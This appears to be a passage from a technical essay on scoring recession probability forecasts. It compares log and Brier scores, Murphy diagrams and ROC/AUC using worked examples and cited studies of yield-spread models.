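Every fitted recession model breaks the second condition, and the yield study's coefficients were estimated from only five recessions. Patton simulated a series that depends on its own last five values and fitted two models to the latest 36 observations. The correct model, with five lags, did better under squared error, but a model with two lags did better under some other loss functions that were equally valid for forecasting an average, because it had fewer coefficients to estimate.

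Estimation error doesn't always make scores disagree about which forecast is better. If two forecasts equal the true probability plus symmetric noise, Krüger and Ziegel find that the less noisy one does better under every proper score, provided the noise carries no information about the outcome. But large noise can't be symmetric when a recession is unlikely. A forecast for a month with a 2% risk can be too low by at most two percentage points, but it can be too high by much more.

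The third condition is hard to meet even in theory. Suppose a logit on both yields gave exactly the true probability of recession. For any given spread, the benchmark would then have to match the average of those probabilities over all the interest rate levels that could accompany that spread. An average of different logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve, so the benchmark would be at least slightly misspecified. The problem is more serious if the relationship between yields and recessions changes over time, as the effect of the level of rates may have.

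When a model is misspecified, its estimated coefficients also depend on the score used to fit it. In *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015) fitted a misspecified logit to a million simulated observations. The slope was 0.60 when they used the log score and 0.51 when they used the Brier score. For another simulated process, the slopes were 0.43 and 0.57. At some decision thresholds, the two fits led to different decisions in 15% or more of cases. With a correct model, the choice of score would have made no difference in such a large sample.

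The yield study fitted its models by maximising the likelihood, with or without a penalty, but evaluated them by squared error in a footnote. Models fitted to minimise squared error would have had different coefficients and possibly different RMs.

### Why the scores part near 0 and 1

When a forecast misses the true chance $q$ by a small amount, its expected loss under the log score is close to a multiple of its expected loss under the Brier score. The expected loss in log score, compared with announcing $q$, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its slope in $p$ is $(p-q)/[p(1-p)]$, which is zero at $p=q$, and its curvature there is $1/[q(1-q)]$. Near $q$, the loss is therefore about half the curvature times the squared distance:

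$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\approx\frac{(p-q)^2}{2q(1-q)}$$

The numerator is the expected loss under the Brier score. If the true chance were about the same every month and all errors were small, the two scores would give nearly the same ranking. But the denominator falls from 0.5 when the true chance is 50% to 0.24 at 14% and 0.02 at 1%. The same small error therefore adds about 25 times as much to the expected log loss at a true chance of 1% as at 50%, while it adds the same amount to the expected Brier loss at both. As a result, a model that is accurate when recession risk is low can have a better log score but a worse Brier score than a model that is accurate when risk is high.

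The approximation fails for larger errors:

| True chance | Forecast | Loss under the Brier score | Approximate loss in log score | Exact loss in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.0100 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.0081 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.045 | 0.144 |

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes that the Brier score penalizes overestimating and underestimating a probability by the same amount equally. Under the log score, when the true probability is 10%, forecasting 1% adds nearly five times as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 19%.

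Serafini and colleagues show that, for rare events, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast of more than twice the true probability. If the true chance of a recession is 10%, a forecast that it is impossible scores better than a forecast of 21%. *The problem with the Brier score* uses an event that happens once in ten trials to argue that such a ranking is plainly wrong, and that nobody should trust the Brier score to choose between forecasts.

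That goes too far, because the preference for zero makes sense for a group of users whose thresholds for preparing for a recession are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The Brier score amounts to the total loss of such a group. If the true chance of a recession is 10%, a forecast of zero misleads everyone with a threshold below 10%. A forecast of 21% misleads everyone with a threshold between 10% and 21%, which is slightly more people. But many users of recession forecasts probably have low thresholds, because an unexpected recession can cost them much more than unnecessary preparation. Elliott and colleagues mention recessions as a case where such an asymmetry may matter. They also note that common scores, including the log and Brier scores, give thresholds of 10% and 90% equal weight.

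### Ten months and one recession

The two scores can rank forecasters differently, as this invented example shows. One month out of ten is a recession month. Forecaster A gives a 1% chance of recession every month. Forecaster B gives 10% in the recession month and 20% in each of the other nine.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log score | −0.470 | −0.431 |
| Brier score | 0.098 | 0.117 |

Over the ten months, the log scores give a total factor of 1.47 in favour of B, or 1.04 per month. But B's relative mean squared error against A is 1.19, which favours A.

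In the recession month, B gave the outcome ten times the probability that A did and gained 2.30 log points. B lost 0.21 points in each of the other nine months, or 1.92 in total, so it finished ahead. Under the Brier score, B gained only 0.17 in the recession month, because a forecast of 10% was almost as far from the outcome as one of 1%. It lost 0.36 over the other nine months, so A finished ahead.

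The ranking by log score is fragile. If A had said 2% every month instead of 1%, A would have won under both scores. Even the factor of 1.47 is in the lowest of Jeffreys' grades. And a constant forecast of 10% would have beaten both forecasters under both scores, with a log score of −0.325 and a Brier score of 0.090. (That forecast has the benefit of hindsight, but it shows how poor the other two are.)

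Because the scores disagree, the data don't settle which model is better. A forecaster shouldn't pick whichever score gives the preferred answer, or conclude that the models are equally good. It is more useful to find the months that cause the disagreement. Here, those months show that A was far too confident, while B's probabilities were too high in quiet months and lowest just when the recession came. Patton recommends naming one score before anyone makes forecasts, which would at least prevent the choice of score from depending on the result.

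### Murphy diagrams

A forecaster can check all the proper scores at once instead of choosing one. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) does this with a graph called a Murphy diagram. Every proper score adds up the losses of users with different thresholds, and the diagram shows the loss at each threshold.

It plots a model's average loss against the threshold $\theta$, where preparing needlessly costs $\theta$ and failing to prepare for a recession costs $1-\theta$. These are some of its values for A and B:

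| Threshold | A's average loss | B's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 15% | 0.085 | 0.220 |
| 30% | 0.070 | 0.070 |

Users with thresholds between 1% and 10% do better with B, and those with thresholds between 10% and 20% do better with A. Everyone else does equally well with either, because both forecasts lead to the same decisions. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so A's large advantage between 10% and 20% gives it the better score. The log score gives more weight to the low thresholds, where B does better.

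The area under a model's curve is half its Brier score. (In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) scale the losses differently, so the area equals the Brier score.) If one model's curve is never above the other's, that model does at least as well under every proper score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains that if the curves cross, one can construct two proper scores that rank the models differently. Even when RM and the log score favour the same model, the curves may cross, and users with certain thresholds would then be better off with the other model.

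Ehm and colleagues show that, with actual forecasts, checking for a crossing only requires comparing the curves at each probability that either model issued and just below it, not at every threshold. For two models in the yield study's main test, that means at most 590 probabilities.

Ehm and colleagues also apply the diagram to US recession forecasts. They compare the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists state the probability that real GDP will fall, with a probit model based on the yield spread. The test covers current-quarter forecasts for 186 quarters up to mid-2014. The survey has a lower average loss at every threshold, and therefore under every proper score. However, the 95% confidence bands for the difference exclude zero only at low thresholds, and they apply to each threshold separately, so the evidence for the survey is weaker than the diagram suggests.

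The survey also had an advantage in timing, since its members see data published during the quarter, which the probit doesn't use. According to Choi and colleagues, however, Rudebusch and Williams found in 2009 that a simple model based on the spread predicts recessions three and four quarters ahead better than the professionals do.

Such a clear result is unusual when there are few events. Ehm and colleagues also drew curves for ten artificial forecasters that each gave probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster was at least as good as the other at every threshold in only three of the 45 possible pairs. The curves may well cross in a test with three recessions too, and some of the crossings will be due to chance.

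Ehm and colleagues accept Patton's advice to announce the score in advance when forecasters receive a reward for their work. They recommend Murphy diagrams for forecasts that serve many people with different or unknown costs, and published recession probabilities are such forecasts. It helps to mark the thresholds at which known users act, as *A User-Focused Approach* does at 9.5% and 29.5% for thunderstorm forecasts. A crossing of the curves at 60% matters little to someone who would act at 10%.

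### The area under the ROC curve

Choi and colleagues published a full set of results for the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A forecaster picks a threshold and counts every forecast probability above it as a warning. The curve plots the share of recession months with a warning (vertical axis) against the share of other months with a warning (horizontal axis) as the threshold falls from 100% to 0%. If each recession month is paired with each other month, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the recession month the higher probability.

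Halving every probability leaves the AUC unchanged, although it can make the log score and the Brier score much worse. In the ten-month example, A's constant forecast has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. B has the better log score but an AUC of 0, the worst possible, because B gave the recession month a lower probability than any other month.

In a real example from the yield study, at three months, the machine-selected pair with free coefficients has a higher AUC than the benchmark, 0.529 compared with 0.521, but a much lower average log predictive likelihood, −0.459 compared with −0.367. The main test has 31 recession months and 264 others, which makes 8,184 pairs of one recession month and one other month. The larger model put about 65 more of these pairs in the right order, a tiny improvement on a ranking that was already close to guessing. A constant forecast of 14% has a lower AUC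 than either model, at 0.5, but a better log predictive likelihood than both, at −0.342.

The two measures give opposite rankings in five of the main test's 24 comparisons. The simple spread of the selected pair has an AUC at least as high as the benchmark's at every horizon, but its log score is worse at three and six months. This suggests that the selected pairs order the months slightly better even at short horizons, but that the fitted logit converts that order into worse probabilities. If so, recalibrating the probabilities could help. However, the AUC differences at those two horizons are only 0.002 and 0.003, so the better ordering could easily be due to chance.

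Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend using the ROC curve together with a Murphy diagram and a reliability diagram. The reliability diagram plots how often the event happened against the forecast probability, so it would show directly whether a model's probabilities were too high or too low, which the AUC can't show.

A high AUC can also make forecasts of rare events look more useful than they are. *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts* (Lahiri and Yang, 2023) explains that success in the many non-recession months can hide poor results in the few recession months. Suppose a model gives a warning in 90% of recession months and 20% of other months, a good point on a ROC curve. In the yield study's main test, that would mean about 28 correct warnings and 53 false alarms, so only 35% of the warnings would be correct.

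Lahiri and Yang tested the yield spread itself on daily data from 1962 to 2021. With well-chosen thresholds, they found no sign that it had become worse at predicting recessions. But at a threshold that catches about 90% of recession days, so few warnings are correct that Lahiri and Yang call the spread a rather unattractive predictor. They suggest that this is why professional forecasters seem to ignore it, despite its good record in standard regressions. Their criticism applies mainly to yes-or-no warnings. If 35% of warnings are correct, a forecaster can instead report a 35% chance of recession. That is still more than three times the share of recession months in the yield study's main test.
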